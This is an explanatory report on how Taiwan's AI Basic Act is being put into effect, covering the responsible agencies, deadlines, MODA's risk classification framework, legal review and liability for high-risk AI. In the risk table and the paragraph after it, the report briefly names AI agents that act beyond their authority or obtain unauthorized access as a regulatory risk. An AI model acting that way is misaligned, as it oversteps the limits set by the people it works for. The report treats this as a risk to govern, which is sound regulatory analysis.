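# Putting Taiwan's AI Basic Act into effect: the responsible authorities, the rules due and the review of existing law

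## Who is responsible for what, and by when

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法, "the Act") is a framework law that sets principles and tasks for government policy on AI. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025, and President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 14 January 2026. Most of its 20 articles require government bodies to do things such as write rules, fund research, retrain workers or publish results. Very little in the Act immediately changes what companies may do with AI, so its effect depends on how agencies carry out these tasks.

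The official text, *人工智慧基本法* (總統府 [Presidential Office], 2026), defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce, from inputs or sensing, predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. Article 4 lists seven principles the government must follow when it promotes AI: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability.

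A "basic act" in Taiwan sets the direction for a field and leaves the enforceable detail to other statutes. This one contains no licensing scheme and no fines or other penalties for AI developers or users. The Taipei Times noted when the act passed that it had no provisions for enforcing its principles. Penalties were an open question during drafting, and *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, by Chuang and Kuo, lists among the controversies whether a basic act should punish developers or users at all.

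Article 5 comes closest to imposing a duty on companies. AI products or systems must carry clear cautions or warnings if the responsible ministry, after consulting the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), finds them to be high-risk, so a business has nothing to label until an agency has made that finding about its kind of product. Similarly, Article 16 requires agencies to restrict or ban harmful uses "in accordance with law", which in practice means another law that gives them the power. *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, a human rights study that MODA coordinated, points out that the Personal Data Protection Act and the Employment Service Act still apply within their scope when AI is involved.

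### Article 2 and the split between the NSTC and MODA

Article 2 names the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body for science policy and research funding, as the competent authority at the central level, and city and county governments as the competent authorities locally. If a matter falls within the remit of a ministry or commission that already regulates the industry or subject, the article leaves it with that body. Taiwanese law calls such a body a 目的事業主管機關, translated here as "sector authority".

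Much of the responsibility for AI falls to the authority that already regulates the sector where it is used. If a hospital wants to use AI to read scans, the Ministry of Health and Welfare decides whether the use is high-risk and what rules should apply, because it regulates hospitals. MODA supplies the method for classifying the risk, and the health ministry must consult MODA on the high-risk finding. The NSTC has a smaller formal role. Under Article 18, where existing rules do not cover a matter and new ones are not yet in place, the sector authority interprets and applies the law in line with the Act after consulting the NSTC.

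Article 16 charges the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) with promoting a risk classification framework that draws on international standards, and with helping sector authorities write risk-based rules. Article 5 directs MODA, along with other agencies, to provide or recommend tools for testing and verifying AI systems, after consulting industry, academics, civil society groups and legal experts. The ministry's page about the law, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, also lists mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data among its tasks, a duty that Article 13 gives to "the government" without naming an agency.

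The Act's articles on education, budgets, labour, liability and data all begin with "the government shall", leaving readers to guess from Article 2 which authority is meant. In some cases a later document names the responsible authority. For example, Article 17 requires the government to make clear who is liable for high-risk AI and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. MODA's framework assigns these tasks to the sector authority that made the high-risk finding.

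The allocation came out of a dispute with two strands, which press accounts tend to treat as one. The first was whether the Act should name a competent authority at all. The Taipei Times reported that the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which runs the executive but lacks a majority in the legislature, objected that basic laws traditionally do not name one. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party passed the provision over that objection. Chuang and Kuo record a related worry, that choosing an authority early might limit flexibility later. Neither account gives the opposition's reasons. An obvious reason would be that it is hard to hold anyone to a duty addressed to "the government", but this is an inference, and neither party is on record as saying so.

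The other question was which agency should lead. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, the NSTC planned the first draft in 2024, consulted industry and academia, and announced the text on 15 July that year. MODA took over the legislative process in 2025 and began studying the risk framework at the same time. The Cabinet (the Executive Yuan, headed by the premier) approved a draft on 28 August 2025, according to a passing mention in an NSTC official's travel report, 王 (2025), *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*. Legislators proposed as many as 14 versions of their own. The opposition majority then returned the lead role to the NSTC.

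This history supports a case for either agency. The NSTC wrote the first draft, and much of the Act promotes research and industry, which is close to the NSTC's ordinary work. MODA had carried the bill during 2025 and had already begun work on the risk classification framework that Article 16 calls for. Chuang and Kuo report that, although the two were to some extent competing for the job, both told the legislature's committee that certain provisions were inadvisable, and that the opposition kept those provisions anyway.

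Chuang and Kuo also ask whether the NSTC or MODA should manage the subordinate regulations. The Act is clearer on this than their article suggests, since Article 16 has the sector authorities write the risk rules, with MODA assisting. Responsibility is harder to assign for AI products that belong to no single sector. A general-purpose chatbot may give medical, legal and financial advice, and Article 2 has no rule for choosing among the three regulators. The Act leaves coordination across ministries to a committee.

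### The strategy committee and the national guidelines

Article 6 requires the Cabinet to set up a National AI Strategy Special Committee to coordinate, promote and supervise AI affairs nationally. The premier convenes the committee, and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) acts as its secretariat. Its members are scholars and experts, representatives of AI-related civil groups and of industry, ministers without portfolio, heads or representatives of the agencies concerned, and the heads of city and county governments. The committee must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting when an emergency or major incident occurs.

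The committee must also adopt "national AI development guidelines" (國家人工智慧發展綱領), a statement of national strategy. Article 6 sets no deadline for them and specifies almost nothing about their content.

Premier Cho Jung-tai announced the committee at a Cabinet meeting on 21 May 2026, four months after promulgation. The NSTC would lead the drafting of the guidelines and submit them to the committee for review, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). This gives the NSTC more influence than the word "secretariat" implies, because a large committee that may meet only once a year will mostly react to the NSTC's drafts.

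At the first meeting, on 23 June, Cho handed the members their letters of appointment and asked for their advice on clear, forward-looking guidelines, as reported in 三立新聞網's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (2026). The main decision was to adopt a vision of "sovereign AI", the Cabinet's term for a national AI capability with strategic autonomy, to be built on local data and liberal democratic values. The meeting also chose education, health care, finance and justice as the demonstration fields, according to 中央社's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).

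Cho told the meeting that AI policy must not stay at the level of central government and had to draw on local industry and energy. The headline of 陳 (2026), *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, names Chiang Wan-an and Lu Shiow-yen, the KMT mayors of Taipei and Taichung, as absent members. Their attendance matters because local governments are competent authorities under Article 2 and the committee is the only body in which the Act gives them a seat, though one missed meeting proves little about cooperation.

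Chuang and Kuo cite critics who expected the committee to duplicate the Cabinet's existing coordination. This concern has some basis, because Cho said in his opening remarks that the Cabinet had set up a cross-ministry group on digital law in April 2023, in which three ministers without portfolio supervise work on adapting existing rules. Unlike that group, the committee has a statutory basis, and its membership is wider. As 三立新聞網 reported his remarks, Cho did not explain how the two would divide the work.

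By early December 2026 there was no public report that the committee had adopted the guidelines. This is weak evidence that it had not, since a draft can circulate inside government for months without press coverage. The closest official statement came on 17 September, when Su Chen-kang, a deputy head of the NSTC, said the government would take two years after the Act's passage to build mechanisms for risk management and data governance. *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026) reports those remarks but includes nothing from him about the guidelines. A delay would not breach the Act, because the committee met in June and so satisfied its minimum number of meetings for 2026.

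### Three kinds of deadline

The dates for this work come from three sources, which are not equally binding. A deadline in the Act is law, and only the legislature can change it. An accompanying resolution is a request that the legislature adopts with a bill but does not write into the statute. The Cabinet's timetable of 21 May is the premier's instruction to agencies, and he or a successor can revise it.

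| Task | Legal basis | Responsible body | Deadline and its origin | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy committee | Article 6 | Premier; NSTC as secretariat | At least one meeting a year (Act) | First meeting on 23 June 2026 |
| National AI development guidelines | Article 6 | Strategy committee; NSTC drafts | None | No report of adoption |
| Risk classification framework | Article 16 | MODA | None | Version 1.0 dated 7 July 2026 |
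| Tools for testing and verifying AI | Article 5 | MODA and other agencies | None | On MODA's list of future work |
| Risk-based rules for each sector | Article 16 | Sector authorities | January 2028 (Cabinet) | Not yet due |
| Review and repair of existing law | Article 18 | Every agency, for its own rules | Two years from entry into force (Act) | Not yet due |
| Liability and remedies for high-risk AI | Article 17 | "The government"; sector authorities under MODA's framework | None specific to this task | Open |
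| Risk assessment of agencies' own AI use | Article 19 | Every agency that uses AI | July 2026 (Cabinet) | Deadline has passed |
| Internal controls on agencies' own AI use | Article 19 | Every agency that uses AI | "Within a year" (Cabinet) | Start of the year unclear |
| Impact reports on children and youth, human rights, and gender | Accompanying resolutions | MODA with other ministries | Three months after passage (resolutions) | Released on 22 March 2026 |
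| Yearly reports on results | Article 10 | "The government" | Yearly, no first date (Act) | Unclear |

The Act sets only one fixed deadline. Article 18 requires every agency, within two years, to amend or repeal rules that conflict with the Act and make new ones where none apply. The risk classification framework, on which much of the rest depends, has no deadline. MODA (數位發展部) issued it as *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) on 7 July, nearly six months after promulgation. Sector authorities have to follow it when they write their risk rules, so about a quarter of the two years had passed before they had the final method.

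The legislature set a shorter deadline for the impact reports. Its resolution gave the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), the NSTC, the education and health ministries and other agencies until 23 March 2026, three months after the Act's passage. MODA's *AI Impact Assessment* dates the release to 22 March, a day before the deadline. A resolution with a short deadline and a named lead agency thus led to published reports before the Cabinet had announced the strategy committee. However, these were first-stage studies based on expert questionnaires, and such studies are much easier to finish on time than a body of regulation.

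The Cabinet's timetable supplies some deadlines missing from the Act. Article 19 requires agencies to assess the risks of their own AI use and to adopt usage rules or internal controls, but sets no date for either. Cho set July 2026 for the assessments and "within a year" for the controls. Press accounts do not give the start date of that year, which would end in January 2027 if counted from promulgation or May 2027 if counted from his announcement.

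Focus Taiwan reported that ministries must produce regulations and industry guidelines for AI in their fields by January 2028, and adjust existing law where necessary. Article 16 sets no date for this duty, but the reported deadline matches the two years in Article 18. Chung (2026), in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, reports instead that authorities must act on AI risks "at least for management-level employees" before January 2028. Focus Taiwan's version fits the Act better, because the Act does not limit the duty to managers. The phrase Chung uses may be a mistranslation of 管理規範, the Act's term for "management rules".

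The exact deadline in January 2028 depends on when the Act took effect, which by Taiwan's general rules on when laws take effect was 16 January 2026. Article 20 puts the Act into force "from the date of promulgation", which was 14 January. Under Article 13 of the Central Regulation Standard Act (中央法規標準法), the general statute on how Taiwan's laws are made and take effect, a law with this wording takes effect on the third day. Taiwan's constitutional court held in its Interpretation No. 161 that the day of promulgation counts as the first. Most accounts, including Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, give 14 January as the effective date, which would put the deadline about two days earlier. The difference doesn't affect the Cabinet's own target, which names only the month.

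## How ministries classify AI uses by risk

Under Article 16 of the Act, MODA writes the method for judging AI risk, and the sector authorities apply it when they write their rules. The sector authorities also help industries write their own guidelines and codes of conduct. The article ties the rules to "the needs" of managing AI risk, so an authority has some room to conclude that its field needs none.

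The Ministry of Digital Affairs' project web page, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, presents the framework as a common language for ministries. Sector authorities keep the final power and are to turn its principles into binding rules for their own fields. Companies therefore have no duties under the framework itself, which does not directly bind AI use outside government, as Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. Tseng adds in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that later rules based on it will bind such use.

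### From draft to version 1.0

MODA finished about three months late. It had publicly targeted the first quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The ministry says it sent a draft to the Cabinet in March and then waited for approval. But its April report to the legislature, 數位發展部's *業務概況報告* (2026), still describes submission as a future step. The report may have been out of date by the time legislators received it, because the ministry's minutes from May describe the draft as already with the Cabinet.

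Those minutes, 數位發展部's *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026), cover a meeting on 21 May, the day the premier announced the strategy committee. Minister Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬) told his staff to speed up the approval, actively explain the framework to the Cabinet and aim to finish by the end of the month. He also told them to follow public opinion and talk to the people affected, to keep AI development and regulation in balance. The minutes contain no reason for the delay. Version 1.0 came out on 7 July and, as 中央社 reported, took effect at once.

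According to the April report, MODA will revise the framework as it works with sector authorities. The framework also commits the ministry to regular reviews of its list of risks.

### Listing uses and identifying risks

The framework has four steps: list AI uses, identify their risks, assess how serious the harm could be, and respond. A sector authority starts by listing how the industries it regulates use AI or plan to use it. For each use, it records the purpose and process, the type of AI (a large language model or speech recognition, for example), and everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by the system. It must then go through the remaining steps separately for each use, even when several uses rely on the same model.

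The list excludes military AI because the framework covers only civilian applications and leaves systems with a defence purpose to defence law. The Act itself contains no such exclusion. The framework is slightly inconsistent about this boundary, since its own examples of serious harm include an unauditable algorithm in a major defence decision system. It also gives no guidance on systems with both civilian and military uses.

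The authority then compares each use with a table of 20 risk subtypes in three groups.

| Group | Risk subtypes |
|---|---|
| Technical flaws in the AI system (8) | Security holes and attacks; lack of transparency or explainability; behaviour that departs from human intent and social values; dangerous capabilities; harm to privacy and breaches of data protection law; infringement of intellectual property; unfair discrimination or bias; false or misleading information |
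| Problems in use after deployment (6) | Over-reliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and misuse of deepfakes; use in cyberattacks; AI agents acting beyond their authority |
| Effects on society and the environment (6) | Disordered competition among companies and states; concentrated power and unfair sharing of benefits; greater inequality and worse jobs; loss of value in human creative work; environmental harm; cognitive warfare and threats to information sovereignty |

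For each subtype, the regulator ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "No" means that a connection is possible but the risk falls below the threshold for identification. The framework does not define this threshold. Every subtype marked "yes" goes on to the next step.

An expert survey that MODA ran in early 2026 for its impact reports used 18 risk types. The two additions appear to be cognitive warfare and AI agents that exceed their authority, each listed last in its group. Cognitive warfare means using generated content, automated accounts and deepfakes to interfere with public debate, elections and policy. AI agents plan tasks and operate other software by themselves, and they may drift from their instructions or obtain unauthorized access.

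Some of the social entries are hard to check one use at a time. For instance, the concentration of computing power in a few companies comes from the AI industry as a whole, so a transport regulator can hardly find it in a single product.

The table in Taiwan's framework classifies kinds of risk, and the only formal grade for an AI use is "high-risk". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts uses into four levels, which 郭戎晉 lists in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？* as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

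### The test for a high-risk application

The regulator must treat an AI use as a high-risk application if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if no harm has occurred. Basic rights include liberty, privacy and equality, as well as the rights in human rights conventions that Taiwan has made part of its own law. The framework bases this test on the official explanation of Article 17 and the harms listed in Article 5.

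The regulator first judges inherent risk, meaning the harm a use could cause before any law, administrative measure or technical protection reduces it. An AI system that controls a factory robot could kill a worker, so it would be high-risk even if a cage and a cut-off switch made an accident very unlikely. The regulator considers the cage and switch in the next step, when it decides whether existing measures are sufficient.

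This separation prevents a ministry from avoiding the label by pointing to an existing rule, which may be old or badly enforced. But the label gives little information about how dangerous a product is in practice. The category could also become very wide, since almost any AI that handles money, health or personal data might do serious harm without protections.

A lot therefore depends on the word "serious", for which the framework sets no threshold in money, injuries or people affected. Instead, it has a table of illustrations, with a note that they do not describe real situations in Taiwan or replace case-by-case judgment. Regulators must consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are, and MODA advises them to consult experts from several fields if they have trouble deciding.

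A regulator may also tick "cannot yet judge". It then has to monitor the use continuously, collect data and feedback from the people concerned, and reassess at its next inventory, so that it notices a growing risk before harm is confirmed. Until then, the use does not count as high-risk, and companies do not have to provide a warning label. The framework sets no date for the next inventory and no limit on how often a regulator may give this answer, so a ministry reluctant to regulate an industry could keep giving it for years.

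### Choosing a response

After assessing the harm, the regulator rates existing measures as sufficient, partial or insufficient, or records that there are none. Where gaps remain, it plans new measures in proportion to the risk. The framework lists a range of possible measures, which need different legal bases.

| Response | What it can involve | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Industry codes and support | Voluntary codes, self-assessment checklists, training, preference in government purchasing | Article 16 |
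| Information and disclosure | Documents from companies, notices to users, disclosure of AI-generated content | The regulator's own powers |
| Prior review or permission | Impact assessment before launch, outside audits, technical records, event logs, complaint channels | None named in the framework |
| Restriction or prohibition | Limits on a use, or a ban | Article 16 together with the regulator's own statute |
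| Warnings | Clear cautions on high-risk products or systems | Article 5 |
| Liability and remedies | Rules on who is responsible, and compensation or insurance | Article 17 |

The framework uses international standards mainly to guide voluntary measures. It recommends ISO 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO 42001, on AI management systems, as references for industry codes.

Prior review has the least certain legal basis of the options. Article 5 of the Central Regulation Standard Act requires a statute for matters that concern people's rights and duties, so a ministry that wants companies to get permission before launching an AI product will usually need an existing or new law that authorises this.

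A regulator must restrict or ban an AI use if it involves a harm listed in Article 5 of the AI Basic Act, such as injury to life or damage to national security, and current technology cannot effectively control or reduce the risk. If no statute allows the regulator to do this, it must first seek legislation. The high-risk label automatically triggers the warning and the duty to settle liability, but not prior review or a ban.

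The checklist has no field for the consultation with MODA that Article 5 requires, and its instructions treat a "yes" on serious harm as decisive. The framework applies the warning to every high-risk use, but the sentence requiring the warning opens with the best interests of children, which might suggest a narrower duty. Baker McKenzie lists labels for high-risk uses affecting minors as a separate point.

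Regulators must also weigh the harm of not adopting AI, including lost opportunities and weaker services. The high-risk test covers only potential harm from using AI, so it makes most sense to weigh these losses when choosing a response. An AI system that finds tumours doctors miss may still be high-risk, but its benefit is a reason not to adopt a rule that would keep it out of hospitals. The checklist has a field for whether a new measure might hold back AI innovation, but none for what patients or customers lose without the AI.

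### A hypothetical case: credit scoring at a bank

If a bank used machine learning to score loan applicants, the responsible authority would be the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), which regulates Taiwan's banks. This example is invented and does not describe an actual finding by a regulator.

The FSC would begin by recording that the system turns income, repayment history and account data into a score, which loan officers use to approve or refuse loans. The people concerned include the software supplier, the bank and its staff, and the applicants. The FSC would probably tick "yes" for privacy, discrimination and lack of transparency, and also for over-reliance, because staff may accept a score without checking it. It would mark use in cyberattacks "not applicable".

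Two of the framework's examples of serious harm to property apply here: a person fails a credit assessment and has no means of appeal or explanation, and particular groups cannot get basic financial services. The FSC would therefore have good reason to call the use high-risk.

The appeal example also shows how hard the inherent-risk rule is to apply, because the harm consists partly of a missing safeguard. If this bank let applicants appeal to a human officer, a strict reading of the rule would still require the FSC to judge the refusal as though they could not, so the label would stay. If the FSC went by the illustration alone, it might find no serious harm of that kind.

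In deciding how to respond to the risks, the FSC can take existing safeguards into account. Because the Personal Data Protection Act applies, the FSC might rate existing measures as sufficient for privacy but only partial for discrimination and explanation. If banking law gives it the power, it could then require banks to tell applicants about the AI and give reasons for a refusal. It would have to require a warning and settle who is liable for a wrongful refusal. It would also have to consider the benefits applicants would lose without the system, such as quicker decisions. A ban would be hard to justify, because banks can test scoring models for bias and correct them.

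### A procedure without a list

Some other Asian governments tell companies more in advance. Vietnam has issued a list of 46 high-risk AI systems, in force since 15 August, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). South Korea's law names the areas in which AI may count as "high-impact", including loan screening. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이근우, 2026) explains that companies there must check before launch whether their product qualifies. Under official guidance, they consider the severity of the risk and how much a person actually intervenes in the decision. A Korean bank can therefore see from the statute that it has to assess its scoring model, whereas a Taiwanese bank has to wait for the FSC.

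Taiwan's ministries could also classify nearly identical systems differently. The framework lists discrimination in hiring and school admissions together as one example of serious harm to basic rights. The Ministry of Labor would assess software that ranks job applicants, and the Ministry of Education would assess software that ranks students. Their risk labels may differ if one ministry treats human review as part of the system and the other treats it as a safeguard and leaves it out of the assessment.

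The framework does not require ministries to compare results or publish completed checklists. The main check on inconsistency is consultation with MODA, which should see the high-risk findings from every sector. But Article 5 requires consultation only for those findings, so MODA may never learn of a use that a ministry has decided is not high-risk.

MODA defends flexibility as a way to support innovation and cooperate with the people who know each field. In the framework, the ministry puts support and guidance ahead of control and warns that too much regulation could slow technical progress. Deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu (侯宜秀), speaking in New York on 29 September, presented the framework as joint work with ministries and industry to make AI safe, and argued that people adopt only technology they trust. The ministry's account of the speech was carried by 報新聞 (2026) in *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講*.

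Some scholarship supports this caution. 郭戎晉 notes that comprehensive laws such as the EU's may have unforeseen side effects and can run into the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to control it well, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. A repeatable procedure handles this problem better than a fixed list, provided ministries actually repeat it.

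Before version 1.0 of the framework existed, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* criticised the NSTC's draft law for lacking concrete ways to govern AI research, development and deployment. The framework partly addresses this criticism by giving ministries a procedure for AI in use, but the public still cannot tell from it which uses are high-risk.

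The Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?*, written during cross-party talks on the bill, warned that misuse of AI could make existing injustice reinforce itself. This could plausibly happen in credit scoring. A group that cannot get loans builds up no repayment record, and the next scoring model is trained on data that lacks one. The framework's entry on discrimination covers such a case, but it helps only when a ministry examines the particular use.

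In *Beyond AI-Risk-Classifications*, 李 proposes looking past risk grading to ask which AI uses the law should ban outright, starting from the EU's list of prohibited practices. Taiwan's framework has no such list, so each ministry would have to decide this separately, and only at the end of an assessment. In a reader's article in the Liberty Times, *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序*, 再米 (2026) asked the government to turn its division of work into accountability procedures that people can understand. Publishing the completed checklists would be an inexpensive way to start.

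AI in the workplace is an early test of how ministries will use their discretion. MODA and the Ministry of Labor planned to issue guidance in October on AI in hiring, appraisal, monitoring and layoffs, according to *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫* (林承志, 2026). Hou described it as a set of principles, without mandatory penalties for now. Guidance is one of the framework's milder responses and is not a high-risk finding, although the framework's own example of discriminatory hiring suggests that the label could fit. The framework did not require ministries to announce formal findings, so the public might learn of any made since July only when a product carries a warning.

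## How agencies review existing law and write new rules

A ministry that finds an AI risk its current rules do not handle must change a rule or write a new one. Article 18 of the Act makes this part of a wider review. Each agency must check the laws, regulations and administrative measures it is responsible for, looking for rules that do not comply with the Act and matters that no rule covers. It then has two years, until mid-January 2028, to finish making, amending or repealing rules and improving its measures.

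Open conflicts are probably rare, because the Act's principles are too general for many existing rules to contradict. Gaps are likely to be more common but harder to find, since an agency has to know how its industries use AI. MODA's framework helps by having regulators rate existing measures against each risk they identify. But a review that starts from risks will tend to miss rules that block harmless uses of AI, such as a requirement for a handwritten signature. An authority has to read through its own statutes to find those.

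The Act sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. Article 8 of the 2009 statute that gave two UN human rights covenants the force of domestic law required a similar review, in almost the same wording, and also allowed two years. When that period ended in December 2011, some laws still needed changes, including the Assembly and Parade Act, which governs demonstrations.

### What a ministry can change by itself

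The word for "rules" in Article 18 (法規) covers both statutes and regulations. They take very different amounts of time to change.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does it bind companies? | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, often on a Cabinet bill | Yes | Ministry draft, Cabinet approval, committee review, three readings, promulgation |
| Regulation | A ministry, using a power that a statute gives it | Yes, within that power | Public notice of the draft, comments, publication |
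| Guideline | A ministry | No | The ministry's own decision |

A ministry can write a guideline in a few months and a regulation in perhaps a year if it already has the statutory power, but it controls only the first draft of a statute. For example, MODA sent the Cabinet a data-sharing bill on 31 October 2025, and MODA's April 2026 report to the legislature still described the bill as submitted for Cabinet review.

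The legislative calendar makes this harder because only two regular sessions remain between the end of 2026 and the deadline. The legislature normally sits from February to May and from September to December. Its current term ends on 31 January 2028, and ordinary bills it has not passed by then lapse. A ministry whose bill is still in committee at that point will have missed the deadline and must start the legislative process again. The government has no legislative majority, but the opposition parties voted for the Act and may want it carried out.

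Regulations can follow a statute quickly if the ministry prepares both together. According to the April report, an amended Cyber Security Management Act took effect on 1 December 2025, and MODA issued eight subordinate regulations between that month and January. The slow part of the legal review will therefore be changes that the legislature must pass. Article 18 requires agencies to complete the changes, so a bill that the Cabinet has submitted but the legislature has not passed does not satisfy it, even if the ministry did not cause the delay.

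### Why binding duties need a sector law

Many Taiwanese statutes contain a clause that lets the competent authority write enforcement rules (施行細則). The AI Basic Act, as published by the Presidential Office (總統府), has no such clause in its 20 articles, so the NSTC has no general power to turn the Act's principles into duties for companies.

The "management rules" mentioned in Article 16 do not close this gap, because the article does not specify what the rules may require of companies or how authorities may punish a breach. Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act requires a regulation to cite its statutory authority and stay within it, so Article 16 alone would be a weak basis for compulsory duties.

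The AI Basic Act gives agencies no power to fine AI developers. Sector statutes can add enforcement powers, as MODA's work against online fraud shows. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act requires large advertising platforms to verify identities and publish transparency reports, and MODA fined Meta four times under it in 2025, for a total of NT$18.5 million.

Lawyers generally expect such statutes and regulations to follow. Li and Hsiung note in *AI Watch* that sector authorities may later impose AI duties on companies. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, 章忠信 (2026) sees the Act as pushing those authorities to start making and amending the operative laws for AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, Tseng and Cheng expect interpretive guidance and implementing regulations, including definitions of high-risk AI and labelling requirements.

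### Silent laws and conflicting laws

The second paragraph of Article 18 applies until new rules are ready. Where existing rules do not cover a matter, the central sector authority consults the NSTC and then applies the Act directly. It does not need the NSTC's consent, and city and county governments have no role.

The interim rule applies until the ministry makes or amends the required rule, so a ministry that misses the January 2028 deadline can go on using it. This avoids a gap in the law but reduces the pressure on ministries to act on time.

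Article 1 covers the opposite situation, providing that other laws apply where the Act has no provision. Together, the two articles can refer a regulator from the Act to other laws and back again. Suppose an insurer uses AI to refuse a claim and the customer wants an explanation. The Act lists transparency as a principle for government policy but gives the customer no right to an explanation, so under Article 1 the answer has to come from insurance or data protection law. If those laws don't cover this, the interim rule leads back to the Act, which contains only the general principle. The regulator can apply that principle in its own decisions but can hardly use it to impose a new duty on the insurer.

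Article 11 requires the government to improve the rules for AI research and use. If the interpretation or application of those rules conflicts with other rules, promoting new technology and services takes priority, provided the result meets the seven principles in Article 4. Tseng, in *AI Basic Act*, reads this to mean that new technology will "always" take precedence over existing legislation once that condition is met.

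That reading may be too strong, because the Chinese text calls the preference a "priority principle" (優先原則) for interpreting and applying rules. Such a principle can help an official choose between two plausible readings, but it does not obviously override a rule whose meaning is clear. The Act also ranks no higher than other statutes, and under Taiwan's general rules on legislation a specific provision prevails over a general one. The condition narrows Article 11 further, since many rules that hinder AI exist to protect privacy, safety or fairness, which are Article 4 principles.

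These provisions are most likely to conflict over copyright. Article 11 requires the government to provide "reasonable use" (合理使用) measures for AI training, and the Copyright Act uses the same Chinese term for fair use. Tseng suggests that Taiwan may therefore make training data easier to obtain. But Article 13 requires the government to safeguard intellectual property, and Tseng notes that Taiwan's intellectual property authorities have been conservative. In June 2025 a court imposed criminal liability and significant damages on the makers of a database service who had used web crawling.

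An AI developer who copied the same kind of material and relied on Article 11 would be taking a serious risk. The article places duties on the government and does not mention a defence for companies. The interim rule would not help either, because copyright law already has rules on copying. An amendment to the Copyright Act would be a much safer basis for such copying.

### Liability for high-risk AI

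Article 17 identifies a gap in liability for high-risk AI that the government must fill. Its phrase "remedies, compensation or insurance" suggests that one mechanism may be enough. The term for compensation (補償) usually means a payment that does not depend on fault, unlike damages (賠償).

At present, a person injured by an AI system has to claim under general law. Li and Hsiung explain that Taiwan does not recognise an AI system as a legal entity, so the claim must be against a person or company. In their example, the manufacturer of a self-driving car may be liable under Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act, and its user under Article 184 of the Civil Code. A claim against the user normally requires proof of fault, which is hard to provide when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did.

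The better reading is that these general tort provisions decide cases in the meantime, while the government must still clarify liability for high-risk uses. A ministry could argue that the provisions leave no gap because they can apply to almost any injury, but Article 17 would then serve no purpose. The better reading does make it unclear whether the interim rule applies, because that rule covers only matters on which existing rules have "no provision". A cautious ministry may decide that the Civil Code counts as a provision and leave the matter to the courts.

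Research is exempt from Article 17 until developers test the AI in a real environment or use the results to provide a product or service. The exemption limits what the government has to arrange, but a careless researcher can still face an ordinary lawsuit.

The limits of the research exemption matter for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a technology under relaxed rules. Article 11 lets sector authorities set up sandboxes for AI, and Taiwan already had separate sandbox statutes for financial technology and unmanned vehicles. The exemption covers a simulated drive in a laboratory but not a trial on a public road. If the vehicle's AI is high-risk, the government has to settle liability for the trial as well as for later commercial use.

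### A hypothetical case: diagnostic AI in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The software misses one, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the patient starts treatment eight months late. MODA's framework lists a diagnostic-support error with unclear responsibility among its examples of serious harm to life, so the Ministry of Health and Welfare, as the sector authority, would have a strong reason to classify this use as high-risk.

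In its legal review, the ministry would find several relevant statutes. The Medical Devices Act governs the sale of medical software. The Medical Care Act makes doctors liable for negligence that exceeds reasonable clinical discretion, and hospitals liable for their own negligence. Neither act specifies how far a doctor may rely on the software or how the doctor, hospital and supplier should share the loss. It may also be unclear who is responsible if the supplier changes the model after the ministry approves it.

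While it prepares new rules, the ministry could consult the NSTC and issue an interpretation. Citing the Act's principle of human oversight, it might interpret "reasonable clinical discretion" as requiring a doctor to look at the scan independently, which would clarify words already in the statute. It might also ask hospitals to record the software version and output for every scan, so that patients can later prove what happened. That would only be a recommendation unless an existing rule on medical records supports it. The ministry could not create a compensation fund through an interpretation, and Taiwanese judges are free to depart from one, so the patient would still face an uncertain trial.

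Article 11 might matter if the supplier wanted to update the model every month and the device rules did not make clear whether each update needed fresh approval. The ministry could interpret the rules as allowing small updates without it, provided tests showed that the software remained safe. If the rules plainly required approval for every update, the ministry would have to amend them to allow this.

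The permanent repair would probably need all three instruments:

1. The ministry issues guidelines on how doctors should use and check the software.
2. It revises regulations on updates and warnings, as far as the Medical Devices Act allows. MODA's AI evaluation centre, which had tested 90 products and models for companies by the end of 2025, could help design the safety tests.
3. It asks the Cabinet to propose a statutory amendment that divides liability and sets up a fund or compulsory insurance.

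The ministry could complete the first two by January 2028 without a vote in the legislature. The third would help the patient most but is also the most likely to be late.

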